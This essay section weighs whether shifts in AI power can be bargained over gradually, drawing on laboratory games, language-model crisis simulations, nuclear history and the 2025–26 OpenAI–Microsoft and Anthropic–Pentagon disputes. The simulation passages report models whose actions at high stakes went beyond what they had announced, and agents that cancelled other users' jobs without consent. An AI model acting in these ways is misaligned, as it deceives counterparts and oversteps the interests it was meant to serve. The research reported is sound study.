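The prospect of a long future encourages cooperation more when nobody is getting stronger. Tingley cites Pedro Dal Bó's 2005 experiment, in which some subjects played a known number of rounds and others played games that could end at any time but lasted just as long on average. The chance of another round encouraged cooperation, and the number of rounds alone did not explain the effect. If this holds for AI contracts, a relationship with no fixed end should restrain both sides better than an equally long one with a known final year. The benefit may be modest, though, since an earlier experiment on contributions to a public good found only a small difference between playing once and playing repeatedly.

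Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, studied restraint when both sides know which round is the last. In each of eight rounds, a lender decides whether to lend, and the borrower then repays or keeps the money. Most borrowers earned more by keeping it, but a few had different payoffs and did better by repaying. The lender couldn't tell which kind they faced. In theory, even a borrower who would earn more by keeping the money should repay at first, to look like one of the few who do better by repaying, and then default increasingly often as the last round approaches.

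After many repetitions the subjects played roughly this way, except that borrowers repaid more often, and until later in the game, than they should have. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this by assuming that lenders believed there was an extra 17 percent chance of meeting a borrower who preferred to repay. In the chain-store example described earlier, rivals who put the chance of a stubborn chain at 17 percent would wait until the last two towns to test it, while those who put it at 1 percent begin in the last six.

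In a follow-up experiment, *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, Ochs and Neral (1992) got similar results with the same payoffs. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour didn't shift in the direction the theory predicts, and the extra trust that Camerer and Weigelt had estimated didn't fit the new data. The theory seems a decent guide to the general pattern, in which restraint lasts for a while and then fades, but it would be rash to use it to calculate how large a penalty an AI contract needs.

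In these lending games, players benefit from a reputation for honesty. *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) tested a reputation for toughness in a game much like the chain store game. A defender met four or eight challengers in turn, and each challenger saw how the defender had treated the earlier ones. A third of the defenders earned more by fighting a challenger than by giving way. The others earned 160 points if they gave way and 70 if they fought.

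Fighting deterred later challengers, who were significantly more likely to challenge if they had seen a defender back down. In theory, defenders facing four challengers should give way early more often than those facing eight, because they have less to gain from a tough reputation, but the two groups were equally likely to fight early. Defenders also fought too little against early challengers and too much against late ones, when few challengers were left to deter.

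This experiment counts against the incremental view in cases where a strong party wants its counterparts to stay away. Splitting the dispute among several challengers gave defenders a reason to be aggressive, and most of them were, increasingly so as they gained experience. The evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Tingley and Walter cite studies in which honest governments obtained better loans and tough ones deterred separatists, but also three in which reputations had no visible influence on leaders' behaviour.

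### Raising the stakes step by step

*One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested whether groups cooperate better if the stakes rise slowly. The groups played a weakest-link game, in which each member chooses whether to contribute and the group succeeds only if everyone does. Some groups played for high stakes throughout, some started with low stakes and jumped to high stakes after a few periods, and some climbed to the same high stakes gradually. The gradual groups coordinated most successfully once the stakes were high.

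Ye and colleagues explain this by what members learn about each other. Suppose a member of a group of four will gain $5 if everybody contributes and lose $10 if anybody doesn't. Contributing is worthwhile if the chance that all three others will contribute is above two thirds. If the member thinks each of them is 80 percent likely to contribute, the chance that all three will is only 51 percent. If a few successes at low stakes raise the estimate for each to 95 percent, the chance rises to 86 percent. Success at low stakes may be weak evidence of what people will do at much higher ones, which could be why the groups that jumped did worse.

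Of the experiments with people, this one supports the incremental view most directly, but it suggests that the steps after a small start must also be gradual. If developers and governments practise on agreements about labelling AI-generated images and then move straight to one about who can switch off the most powerful systems, they are more like the groups that started small and then jumped.

The game is also easier than most bargains over AI. A member who expects everybody else to contribute does best by contributing too, so there is no temptation to cheat, unlike in Schelling's exchange of donations. The group's success also doesn't make anybody stronger. In an earlier registry entry for the experiment, Asher, Nikolov and Ye (2015) recommended the method for situations with little or no communication and feedback, whereas governments can usually talk, though they may not believe each other.

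### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

Language models have played many of the same games. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes an earlier study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros that collected nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that cheated. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them, while Anthropic's adapted to its opponents. The models' explanations of their choices referred to how long the game was likely to last.

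The imaginary stakes are higher in Payne's newer experiment. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each model played six times against each of the others and once against itself. Every turn, each side announced an intention and chose an action, then learned what the other had done. The action didn't have to match the announced intention. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale where 125 is nuclear signalling, 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 is a threat to launch strategic ones and 1,000 is all-out war. The models were given descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

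Twelve of the games had a deadline, and nine were open-ended. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in the open-ended games and 900 in those with a deadline. Claude's was around 850 in both. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

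If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games, the chance of all six being in games with deadlines would have been about 3 percent. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the scenarios' stories may explain the pattern instead of the deadlines. Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a regime fighting for survival or a fear that the other side would strike first, while the open-ended scenarios included a dispute over an alliance. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's, though he thinks the pattern is consistent enough to point to the deadlines. Running the same story with and without a deadline would be a better test.

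One game shows how restraint can collapse near a known deadline. For most of the crisis, GPT-5.2 made threats that went further than its actions. On turn 18 it announced a serious escalation but took only conventional action. On turn 19, with the deadline close, it chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had noticed the pattern of empty threats and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 resembles the borrower who repays until the last few rounds, but the lender has learned by then to expect a default, while Gemini still expected restraint.

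Claude's behavior is more troubling for the incremental view because it didn't depend on a deadline. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. At middle levels, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time, and at high levels 60 percent. Its opponents could see this from earlier turns but still failed to adjust. If an AI system's honesty depends on the stakes in this way, its honesty in many small bargains is poor evidence of what it will do in a decisive encounter.

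GPT-5.2's restraint also hurt it in the open-ended games. It said it would hold back and then did, so its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. Payne suspects that training GPT-5.2 to please human raters made it less likely to escalate, and that the prospect of imminent defeat could override this tendency. He can't confirm this from outside OpenAI.

Threats mostly failed, with the opponent backing down after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions. If an opponent in the game of Chicken described earlier swerved that rarely, a driver would average −6.25 by driving straight and 0.25 by swerving, so an aggressive commitment would be a bad choice. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when losing.

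The rules may explain much of this. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, whether or not the other side backed down. The game could end through conquest, surrender, mutual destruction or running out of turns, but not through an agreed division. The game was therefore close to a single decisive encounter, and the incremental argument that reputation keeps parties calm doesn't cover such encounters.

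### A separate agent for every user

Much of the incremental transition would consist of more routine encounters, in which agents act for different people who want the same thing. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) ran 77 such scenarios in four settings. Researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs overnight, programmers competed to get their changes tested before a release, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups ordered food or booked trips together. In each setting, Paliskara and colleagues compared a team of agents, one for each user, with a single coordinator agent that served everybody.

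The table shows the results for two Claude models when team members could send each other messages. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The clinic row gives the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
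|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, one person in each group had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured these requests about twice as often as the team did.

Overly hard bargaining rarely caused the agents' failures. When teams sharing a budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 percent to 10 percent. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. They succeeded 81 percent of the time when they had only the clinic's shared notes and calendar, and 70 percent when they could also message each other. The hope that AI agents will settle everyday conflicts by making negotiation easier depends on the agents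 using that opportunity well.

Some models were aggressive. In the budget setting, the GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually produced more value than other runs of the same scenario, so a company that judged its agents only by total output might well prefer those that ignored other people's claims.

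The group orders come closest to a commitment race. The special request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94 percent of runs, but the agent had seen it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. It honoured the request 56 to 68 percent of the time when it had seen it before ordering, compared with 19 to 36 percent when it hadn't. These agents committed too early by accident, whereas a party in a commitment race does so on purpose and may even prefer not to read its messages, because it can't yield to a demand it hasn't seen.

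Accidents of this kind are fairly easy to prevent. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed group orders with a rule that blocked any order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 percent of them, compared with 46 percent when they reran the same cases without the rule. In the budget setting, adding a lead agent improved teams of every size, and the best version of the lead did better than the coordinator in groups of four and eight. Clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success at the clinic from 71 percent to 95 percent.

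These remedies suggest that many small bargains can work well if somebody sets the procedure. But the remedies also need an authority that all the users accept. A hospital can provide one for its own calendar, but nobody provides one for rival governments. Each run also started from scratch, so an agent that cancelled somebody's job did not carry a bad reputation into the next run.

### From the laboratory to real bargains

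Tingley's students earned about $20 for an hour's work. People playing for that little may turn down a low offer out of spite, or stop paying attention, and Tingley and Walter found that some of their subjects cared little about making money and others never learned to play well. Governments have more at stake and employ people to think through their decisions, but that might not make them more peaceful. With practice, Tingley's students played more as the theory predicts, which in the longer game meant refusing more offers.

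The games were also short. Tingley's "long" future lasted 3.3 periods on average, far less than the decades over which governments expect to deal with each other. In his model, fighting increases as the future matters more, so a real power shift of the same size and suddenness should be more dangerous than his experiment suggests, unless fighting also does much more damage.

Language models' behavior depends as much on their instructions as on the stakes. Payne told whichever model led one of the two countries that its leader was unpredictable and dramatic, and Gemini then described its unpredictability as a strategic asset. In every crisis between a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted, but the rising side had been told that its opportunity might not come again. Payne answers that each model kept its own style whichever country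 it led. That is good evidence that the differences between models are real, but not of how any of them would negotiate without an assigned role.

Results for people may not apply to AI agents, and vice versa. Payne cites a 2024 study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Agents can also make choices that are too similar. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and AI agents received the same warning before choosing between roads, each of which became slower as more travellers chose it. The people spread out more. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged under an hour per journey, and no agent did. The agents hadn't communicated, so a rule against collusion wouldn't have helped.

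Newer models have replaced the three that Payne tested, and his results vary too much between models to predict how their successors will behave. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance dispute, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, but when Claude Sonnet 4 played itself, the crisis turned nuclear on turn 4 and ended by turn 7. Anyone planning to let a new model negotiate would have to test that model with and without a deadline and at both low and high stakes, because its behaviour in one of these conditions may not reliably predict its behaviour in the others.

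## The historical record of large shifts in power

### Expected shifts and how often they lead to war

Governments have faced shifts in power with far more at stake than the dollar Tingley's students were dividing, and historians have often blamed those shifts for wars. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, one meant to stop a rival from growing stronger.

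Taylor started from wars and looked for their causes, so his claim leaves out the shifts that passed peacefully. Statistical studies include those shifts. The teaching text *Commitment Problems* describes a simple version, which takes every pair of countries in every year and tests whether a military dispute was more likely when the balance of power between them was about to change. The weakness of this method is that leaders can react only to changes they expect, and they may not have expected the changes that followed.

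Bell and Johnson tried to measure expectations about future power in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They built a statistical model of countries' future power and used it to estimate a country's chance of winning a later war. The higher a country's estimated chance, the more likely another country was to start a war against it in the present.

This supports the theory behind Powell's condition, but war is so rare that even a strong effect would leave most shifts peaceful. Suppose war breaks out in one of every 10,000 pairs of countries in a given year, and an expected shift triples the risk. Of 10,000 pairs facing such a shift, 9,997 would still avoid war that year.

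Averages of this kind may be a poor guide to an extreme shift. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) concludes from a formal model that less probable but more extreme shifts are the most dangerous. A decisive strategic advantage through AI would be such a shift, because many governments doubt it will happen but would lose a great deal if it did. The paper's data on pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992 support a different prediction, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely. In the simpler model described earlier, a one-in-five chance of losing 50 percentage points is just as dangerous as a certain loss of 10, so the conclusion about extreme shifts depends on the model.

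The statistics may also understate the danger because governments sometimes defuse a shift before it leads to war. Chadefaux proves that in a simple two-period model, no shift causes war, however large or fast, if the countries can bargain over power itself. The rising country gives up enough weapons or forward positions to make its promises believable. India and Pakistan, for example, pulled their troops back from their border in 2002. But such a step may achieve little. In another of his examples, France withdrew its troops ten kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914, and Germany declared war on it four days later.

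Chadefaux also finds that Fearon's peaceful transfer of territory in small slices can fail if one side is more patient than the other, or if there are more than two parties. Both conditions are likely with AI. The weapons in his basic model are useful only for fighting, whereas an AI developer's computers also earn money, so the developer would lose more by giving them up.

### Attacking on suspicion

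A bargain over power works only if each side can see what the other is building. In a model by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, if every weapons programme is visible, no country starts one that is sure to provoke an attack, and there is no war. If a programme might go unnoticed, a country may gamble on finishing it, and its rival may attack without knowing whether the programme exists.

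Suppose, as a simple case, that the rival would lose 20 by attacking, which reliably stops the programme, and 100 if the programme were finished. The rival should attack if it thinks the programme is more than 20 percent likely to exist. If it attacks at exactly that level of suspicion, and its suspicions are accurate on average, four attacks in five will hit a country that has no programme. If it would lose only 5 by attacking, the threshold falls to 5 percent, and 19 in 20 attacks at that threshold are mistakes. So a method of attack that does the attacker little harm, such as sabotaging a data centre over the internet, could make mistaken attacks more common. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

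Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, compare that model with their own, in which the rival knows that the programme exists but not how far it has got. Both kinds of doubt apply to AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that observers can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images, but it is far harder to tell from outside which algorithms it is running. A government could therefore know that a rival has an AI programme but be badly wrong about its progress, as the United States was about the Soviet atomic bomb.

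### The Baruch Plan

The American nuclear monopoly lasted just over four years, from the first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* The monopoly followed one of the largest jumps recorded in the AI Impacts survey, so it should have led to a decisive encounter if sudden jumps in capability generally do.

American officials tried to settle the control of nuclear weapons in one great bargain. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the attempt to a March 1946 report by a State Department committee and a group of scientists that included Robert Oppenheimer. The report proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain a great advantage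 if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. His version removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. The Soviet Union replied within days with its own plan, which called for destroying all atomic bombs within three months and keeping the veto. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

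The plan failed partly because of the order of its stages. Schelling's instalments build trust because each side risks a similar, small amount at every step, but this plan required the Soviet Union to go first. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that the plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. The Soviet proposal had the opposite fault, because it required the United States to disarm almost immediately.

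Inspection was a further problem because inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret bomb programme would also have learned where to aim an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe can't think of a scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without the Soviet Union seeing it as a threat to its existence. AI inspections could have the same problem if checking what a data centre does also reveals how to disable it or copy its models.

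The veto dispute is a small example of how commitments can obstruct an agreement. The veto had almost no strategic value, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission. But Baruch had told the public so often how much the issue mattered that he had little room to compromise.

He probably couldn't have saved the plan anyway. Stalin had fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945, and many American officials didn't see an arms race as an urgent worry because they expected their lead to last a long time. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have been enough. They rely mainly on American sources, though, because historians know much less about Soviet decisions.

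### Why the United States didn't use its monopoly

Many people wanted to use the bomb to force a settlement. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed a pure example of an aggressive commitment, an ultimatum that the United States would drop atomic bombs on the Soviet Union's nuclear facilities unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. Several senior generals favoured using force, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, known for his pacifism, called for threatening war. In June 1946, the month Baruch presented his plan, Truman wrote himself a note about getting plenty of bombs and dropping "one on Stalin" (quoted in Bas and Coe). Gentile, writing about American postwar planning, describes the idea of preventive war as widespread, but says that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans prided themselves on never striking first.

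Historians disagree about why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. One explanation is that a war would have been too difficult and dangerous. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could have retaliated in Europe. Another explanation is moral, since an unprovoked attack would have killed millions of civilians and the public would probably not have supported it. Many officials also thought they could contain the Soviet Union with alliances and economic aid.

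Bas and Coe suggest that cost may not be the whole explanation. When the United States did rearm, after the Soviet test and the start of the Korean War, it needed only two years, so it could have been ready by 1948. In their view, it may have seen no need to hurry, because its intelligence agencies expected a Soviet test by 1953 and thought one in 1951 or 1952 unlikely.

A country has more reason to wait if it expects its rival's breakthrough to be distant. Suppose again that fighting destroys a tenth of the total and the discount factor is 0.95. The country would win a war with probability 0.8 while it alone has the weapon, and with probability 0.5 once its rival has it too. Fighting now is worth 0.72. If the country waits a year and the rival makes no breakthrough, it can still fight on the same terms after a year of peace. If the rival succeeds, the country can keep at most 0.55. Waiting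 is better if the country thinks the rival's chance of success that year is below about 9 percent. By American estimates, the Soviet chance in 1949 was well below that.

On Bas and Coe's account, the American nuclear monopoly ended peacefully partly because of a forecasting error. Some analysts believed that the United States controlled the world's supply of uranium, and they underestimated Soviet scientists and spies. The Soviet Union had good reason to hide its progress, because a rival that knew about it might have attacked just before the bomb was finished. Bas and Coe accept that the record is also consistent with the explanations based on cost and morality. But if they are right, a government that measured a rival's AI progress accurately might be more dangerous than one that overestimated its own lead.

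The American nuclear monopoly was also less useful in negotiations than US officials had hoped. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, began as a hawk but became more willing to cooperate when he saw that having the bomb wasn't getting him concessions from the Soviet Union. The monopoly may still have made the Soviet Union more cautious. Bas and Coe note that Stalin avoided provoking the United States to the point of war until the Soviet Union had its own bomb, and then approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950.

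AI might give its owner an advantage that is easier to use than the atomic bomb was. An atomic attack meant openly killing huge numbers of people, with too few bombs to be sure of winning. A country with far better AI might be able to disable a rival's weapons or communications with little bloodshed, so expected losses and moral objections would restrain it less. A lead in AI could also grow if the systems improve their successors, whereas the bomb did not speed up the research that produced it.

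### Partial agreements and October 1962

The United States and the Soviet Union spent the following decades settling parts of what the Baruch Plan had tried to settle at once. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) describes how limits on testing and on the spread of weapons eventually followed the plan's failure. An international agency began inspecting civilian nuclear work after 1957. A 1963 treaty banned most nuclear tests, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed most other countries to doing without nuclear weapons. The first SALT agreements, signed in 1972, limited American and Soviet missiles, though one of the agreements was set to last only five years. In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles.

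The history of nuclear weapons is good evidence that a jump in capability need not produce a decisive bargain. Nobody had to agree in 1946 on who would control the weapons forever, and later governments could make deals that Truman and Stalin couldn't. But the early agreements did little to limit the danger. The number of weapons had passed 10,000 by 1959. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* acknowledges that the SALT treaties largely failed to reduce existing arsenals, but credits them with preparing the way for later cuts.

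The parties were also in a very different position by then. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading further. A country that can already retaliate after any attack gains little from more bombs, so the superpowers could accept limits without fearing that a small difference in arsenals would be fatal. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which more capable AI stops being useful. If there isn't one, AI developers may never reach the stalemate that made arms control possible.

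In October 1962 the gradual process nearly ended in disaster. The Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, which, Chadefaux points out, would have sharply increased its bargaining power once they were operational. The United States therefore had a reason to act within days, and President Kennedy announced a naval blockade. On 27 October a Soviet missile crew shot down an American spy plane over the island, and the officers of a Soviet submarine reportedly argued about whether to fire a nuclear torpedo at the ships harassing them. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

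During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy kept his agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey secret, which let him make a concession without appearing to yield to a threat. Concern for reputation has a drawback in small bargains, because a leader who worries about the next dispute may find it harder to back down in the current one, even when backing down would prevent a catastrophe. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

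The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was a decisive encounter amid a series of smaller ones, because a nuclear war would have harmed both countries more than all their later dealings could have benefited them. A 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year adds up to about a 33 percent chance over 40 years. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but it is a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing strong conclusions from one outcome that a large shock could have changed.

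### Britain's machines and skilled workers

Britain lost its early industrial lead without any major negotiation. From 1719, anyone who recruited skilled workers to go abroad faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison for a first offence. Workers who ignored an order to come home could lose their right to inherit property. In 1774 Parliament also banned the export of textile machinery, and it later extended the ban to other trades.

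People got around the bans. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771, and by 1784 a German merchant was running a copy near Düsseldorf, which he also called Cromford. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English mill, memorized the design of the machines and sailed to the United States in 1789. Within about a year he was spinning cotton in Rhode Island. Parliament let skilled workers leave freely from 1824 and ended the machinery ban in 1843, partly because British machine makers wanted to sell abroad.

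Each of these transfers was a private bargain between an employer who wanted the technology and someone who could supply it. No foreign government had to threaten Britain to get its machines, and Britain had no single rival whose progress it could stop by going to war. This is the historical case that looks most like the incremental transition.

The bomb's secrets leaked faster, though they were guarded far more closely. The German mill opened about 13 years after Arkwright's, while the Soviet Union needed only four years to copy the bomb. One reason is that the Soviet state put enormous resources into its project. It also had help from spies and from the Americans. In August 1945 the United States published an official account of how it had made the bomb, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. Hatz describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that even an AI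 project as secure as the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos would leak its key ideas at a similar rate, and its rivals would stay close behind.

AI resembles the textile industry in that private companies develop it, it is useful in ordinary business, and researchers can take ideas with them when they change jobs. A stolen model is also easier to use than a stolen machine design. But nobody could memorize how to build an advanced chip factory. Chips are more like uranium, a scarce input that a few countries can try to withhold, and Hatz finds that many proposals for governing AI rely on controlling them. The American mistake about uranium suggests that a government could easily overestimate how long such controls would delay other countries.

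Technology that spreads through trade can still lead to war. In the early nineteenth century, European ships began selling muskets to Maori tribes on the northern coast of New Zealand. The first tribes to acquire muskets attacked tribes that had none, and by some estimates the fighting over the next 30 years reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe explain the Musket Wars as preventive, arguing that the northern tribes knew others would soon have muskets too and attacked while they still had the advantage. Other explanations are possible, since muskets also made attacking less risky, and potatoes, another import, made long raids easier to supply. Although trade delivered the muskets a few at a time, each delivery could leave one tribe briefly able to destroy its neighbours.

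Britain's industrial technology spread mainly to countries that already had merchants, workshops and skilled workers who could use the new machines. Other countries fell further behind. In 1842, a year before Parliament lifted the ban on exporting machinery, Britain ended a war with China in which its iron steamship *Nemesis* had destroyed wooden war junks. China had to give up Hong Kong, open five ports and pay 21 million silver dollars. If American and Chinese AI companies stay within months of each other, neither country may be able to dictate terms to the other, but either might be able to dictate them to a country with no advanced AI of its own.

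## How control over AI was bargained over in 2025 and 2026

Far fewer parties bargained over the most capable AI systems in 2025 and 2026 than over Britain's machines, which spread through so many private deals that Parliament couldn't stop them. American and European officials often took part in the bargaining over AI, though in one case a company made the decision alone.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

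Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $10 billion in 2023. In return, it received rights to OpenAI's technology, which it would lose if OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows this condition through several versions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a definition that would be very hard to apply in a contract dispute. A 2023 agreement, which became known in 2024, instead defined AGI as systems able to earn the maximum profit owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.

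A clause like this puts something close to a decisive encounter into a commercial contract, because one announcement can matter more than years of ordinary business. If the rights were worth $10 billion a year to Microsoft and had seven years to run, a declaration of AGI tomorrow would cost it $70 billion. Microsoft would therefore pay a great deal to dispute a declaration, and OpenAI would have a similar reason to make one early.

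By June 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI had been trying to rewrite their contract for months. OpenAI had promised investors that it would restructure, and it needed Microsoft's consent. Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025) reports that OpenAI was considering a "nuclear option" of accusing Microsoft of breaking antitrust law. Microsoft responded by threatening to walk away from the talks, according to Siegler (2025), who cites the Financial Times. Neither threat was an aggressive commitment, because neither company had bound itself to carry it out. Both companies were also becoming less dependent on each other. Microsoft had begun offering xAI's Grok models on Azure, its cloud service, and OpenAI had arranged for computing power from Oracle, SoftBank and Google. These moves may have mattered more than the threats, since they improved what each company could expect if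 the talks failed.

The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025. According to Microsoft (2025), it received a stake of roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, which values OpenAI at about $500 billion. OpenAI could no longer trigger the AGI clause alone, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The clause also mattered less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft would still lose its exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

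That agreement lasted six months. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, and the same day Microsoft published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that the October terms still stood, including the definition of AGI. Three weeks later, Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026) described a dispute over Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents, which Amazon's cloud was going to offer. "We will sue them if they breach it," said a person familiar with Microsoft's position. Microsoft and OpenAI kept talking and, instead of going to court, changed the contract on 27 April. Under the new terms, set out by Microsoft (2026), OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a cap, and no longer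 depend on OpenAI's technological progress. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer has any effect.

The best evidence for the incremental view in this period is that Microsoft and OpenAI, facing a single event worth tens of billions of dollars, first reduced how much depended on it and then removed it from their contract. Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI probably helped. Microsoft loses about $270 million for every $1 billion drop in OpenAI's value, so a lawsuit would have been expensive even if Microsoft had won.

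However, the terms also settled who may use OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that outperform people at most work. Six years is a very long time at the recent pace of AI progress, and nobody outside the two companies had a vote on the terms.

Elon Musk's SpaceX bought the coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* reports that OpenAI then ended Cursor's contract, citing alleged breaches of past contracts by other companies Musk owns. An owner's reputation at one company may therefore affect how others treat the next company he buys, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already feuding with Musk and may have wanted to end the contract anyway.

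### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went very differently. Military and intelligence agencies were already using Claude for tasks such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, but Anthropic's contracts ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the timeline from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and demanded that the company accept the new term by 27 February, at 5:01 p.m. according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*.

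A day before the deadline, Amodei publicly refused to drop Anthropic's safeguards. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to comply. He said the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. He argued that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He was also concerned that much of the surveillance AI makes possible is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anybody's life. He offered to keep supplying Claude, on the terms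 Anthropic had proposed, until the department found a replacement.

When the deadline passed, the government carried out the first two threats and went further. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. He also said the two sides had had productive conversations in the previous several days. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products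 within 180 days.

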